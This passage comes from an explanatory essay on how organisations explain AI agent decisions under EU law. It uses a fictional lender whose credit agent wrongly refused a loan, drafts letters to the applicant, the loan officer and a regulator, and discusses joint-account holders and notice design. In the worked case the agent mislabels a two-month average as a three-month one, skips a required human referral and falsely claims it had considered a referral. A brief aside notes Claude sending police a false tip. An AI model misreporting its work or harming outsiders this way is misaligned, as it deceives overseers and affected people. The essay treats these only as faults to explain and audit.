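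AI did not make every question harder to answer. Before the municipality introduced the tool, an appeals assessor could not determine whether staff had followed the procedure, because staff made decisions in informal meetings and kept few records. In the designs where the tool took over the scoring, the assessor could partly answer this question. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions and required the provider to disclose which applicants had been scored by people. Both changes improved the answers for several roles.

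Brännström and colleagues studied one organisation and graded the answers themselves, and their method does not test whether people understand an answer. It is still a good way to plan explanations. In the loan case, the applicant knows what she earned in the missing month, while the lender knows that a month is missing. Neither can combine these facts if the letter gives her only the average of 410 euros, but if it lists the monthly figures of 380 and 440, she can see which month the lender left out.

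### Three explanations of one refusal

Now that the bank has supplied the third statement, the fictional lender could write this to the applicant.

> Our automated system refused your application for 12,000 euros, and no member of staff reviewed it. We should have averaged your disposable income over three months, but one of the three statements we requested from your bank did not arrive. The system averaged the other two, which showed 380 and 440 euros, and compared the result, 410 euros, with our minimum of 450. We made two mistakes. We should not have decided without the third statement, and our rules require a loan officer to review a result this close to the minimum. We now have the third statement, which shows 740 euros and brings your average to 520. An officer will decide your application again within five working days. You can send her documents or comments, and you can complain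 to the data protection authority.

The letter includes the monthly figures so that the applicant can check them. It also includes the referral rule, because she could not otherwise know that the lender had broken it. It leaves out the exact limits of the referral band, which she does not need once the lender admits the mistake. It also leaves out the agent's unsupported claim that it had considered a referral. Despite the replays, the letter does not promise approval, because the officer now makes the decision.

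Her note can be shorter and more technical.

> This application needs a new decision from you. The agent's request for the third statement failed, and the agent did not try again. It averaged the two amounts it had, 380 and 440 euros, and labelled the result a three-month average. At 410 euros, the case should have come to you. The third statement is now on file and shows 740 euros, which brings the three-month average to 520 euros. The 740 euros is nearly twice the lowest month's income, so whether the income is regular needs to be checked. You can approve the application, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

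The officer has to judge the applicant's finances, so the note directs her to the evidence and to the one figure that needs attention. It omits the results of the replays because, if she knew that the agent usually approves this application, she might follow the agent again, and her review would add little. It also omits the model's version number, which would not help her.

A supervisory authority needs to know whether the lender complied with the law and whether the same fault affected other people.

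> Our credit agent refused this application without human review. It ran on model version 5, with agent instructions version 12 and lending rules version 3. A request for the third bank statement failed at 10:14:07, and the agent averaged the other two at 10:14:12. No software enforced the requirement for three statements or the referral of results between 405 and 495 euros. We restored the agent to the point after the failed request and ran it 20 times unchanged, 20 times with the missing statement supplied, and 20 times with the referral rule enforced in software. It refused 17 times when unchanged and never in the other two versions. These tests show how the agent usually behaves but cannot prove how the original run would have ended. We have stopped the agent from sending refusals and are searching for other decisions with a missing statement or a missed referral. We attach the full test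 results, along with the log, instructions and rules, in which we have marked the parts we consider trade secrets.

The authority gets the replay results and their limits, because it has to judge how good the lender's evidence is. It also gets the exact band and the full instructions, which show whether the agent ever received the referral rule. The bank statements stay in the loan file, but the authority can ask for them.

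All three texts must agree on the facts. If the lender blamed the applicant's bank in its letter to her but a missing software check in its report to the authority, it would be misleading one of them. Writing all three texts from one checked account of the run makes this less likely.

### People who never used the agent

The joint account holder has no right to an explanation of the refusal under Article 86 or Article 22, because the lender made no decision about her. But the agent read her transactions. Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company that obtains a person's data from another source to inform that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 15 lets her ask what data the lender holds about her, where it came from and why the lender used it.

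The lender has to answer the other holder of the shared account without revealing the applicant's affairs. It can tell her that it read three months of the account's statements to calculate another person's disposable income, and how long it will keep them. It should not tell her that it refused the loan. If she suspects that the lender counted her spending as the applicant's, she can ask it to correct the data, which might also change the applicant's result.

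Agents that work for private individuals create a harder case. Malcolm gives the example of an agent that searches a user's contacts to send event invitations. The contacts never agreed to this and may not know the agent exists. Data protection law generally exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so the contacts may have no claim against the user. Whether they have one against the company behind the agent depends on whether that company is a controller, which is why the ICO's broad reading matters.

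Some people affected by an agent have no data protection right. The police officers who received Claude's false tip had an obvious interest in an explanation, but the tip may not have contained their personal data. An organisation harmed in this way depends on the company's willingness to explain, a contract or a lawsuit.

### The burden of repeated notices

More notices during a run would give people more opportunities to object, but many people ignore notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 people sign up for an invented social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly all the participants missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

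If the fictional lender notified applicants of every outside action, each would get six messages: one for the form, one for the credit bureau, three for the statements and one for the decision. At 10,000 applications a year, that makes 60,000 messages, most of which would require no response. Suppose instead that it sent a message only when a statement was missing, in 5% of cases. It would send 500, and each would ask the applicant for something:

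> We have received only two of your three bank statements. Please send us the third. We will not decide your application until we have it or have spoken to you.

This message would probably have prevented the wrongful refusal. A notice during a run is most useful when the person can still change the outcome or has information the agent lacks. The notice that she is dealing with AI, which Article 50 requires, can stay at the start. The lender can keep the other steps available for anyone who wants to look them up.

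This approach is weak because the lender decides in advance which events are worth a message. An applicant might care that the agent contacted a particular credit bureau, even if nothing went wrong. A page listing each completed step would let her see this without sending everyone else more messages. The joint account holder has no login to view the page and may need a separate notice.

### Whether explanations help people

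Explanations can make a process seem fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using a hypothetical loan decision with 267 participants. Participants who received an explanation were more satisfied with the information, and those who could contest the decision thought the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved perceptions of fairness.

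An explanation can seem fair without helping people find a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

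Each experiment used a single prediction, and neither measured whether people with a real grievance got a wrong decision overturned, so they are weak evidence about explanations of an agent's run. They still support keeping the applicant's letter short and naming the fault openly, because a reader who has to find the missing month in a list of steps may overlook it.

The lender can test its own letters more directly by giving a draft to people who have not seen the case, asking them what went wrong and what they would do next, and rewriting the letter if many answer "my income was too low". Once the letters are in use, it could record how many recipients contest a decision, what evidence they send and how often an officer changes the result. A low number of complaints would prove little by itself, because people who do not understand a refusal may accept it.
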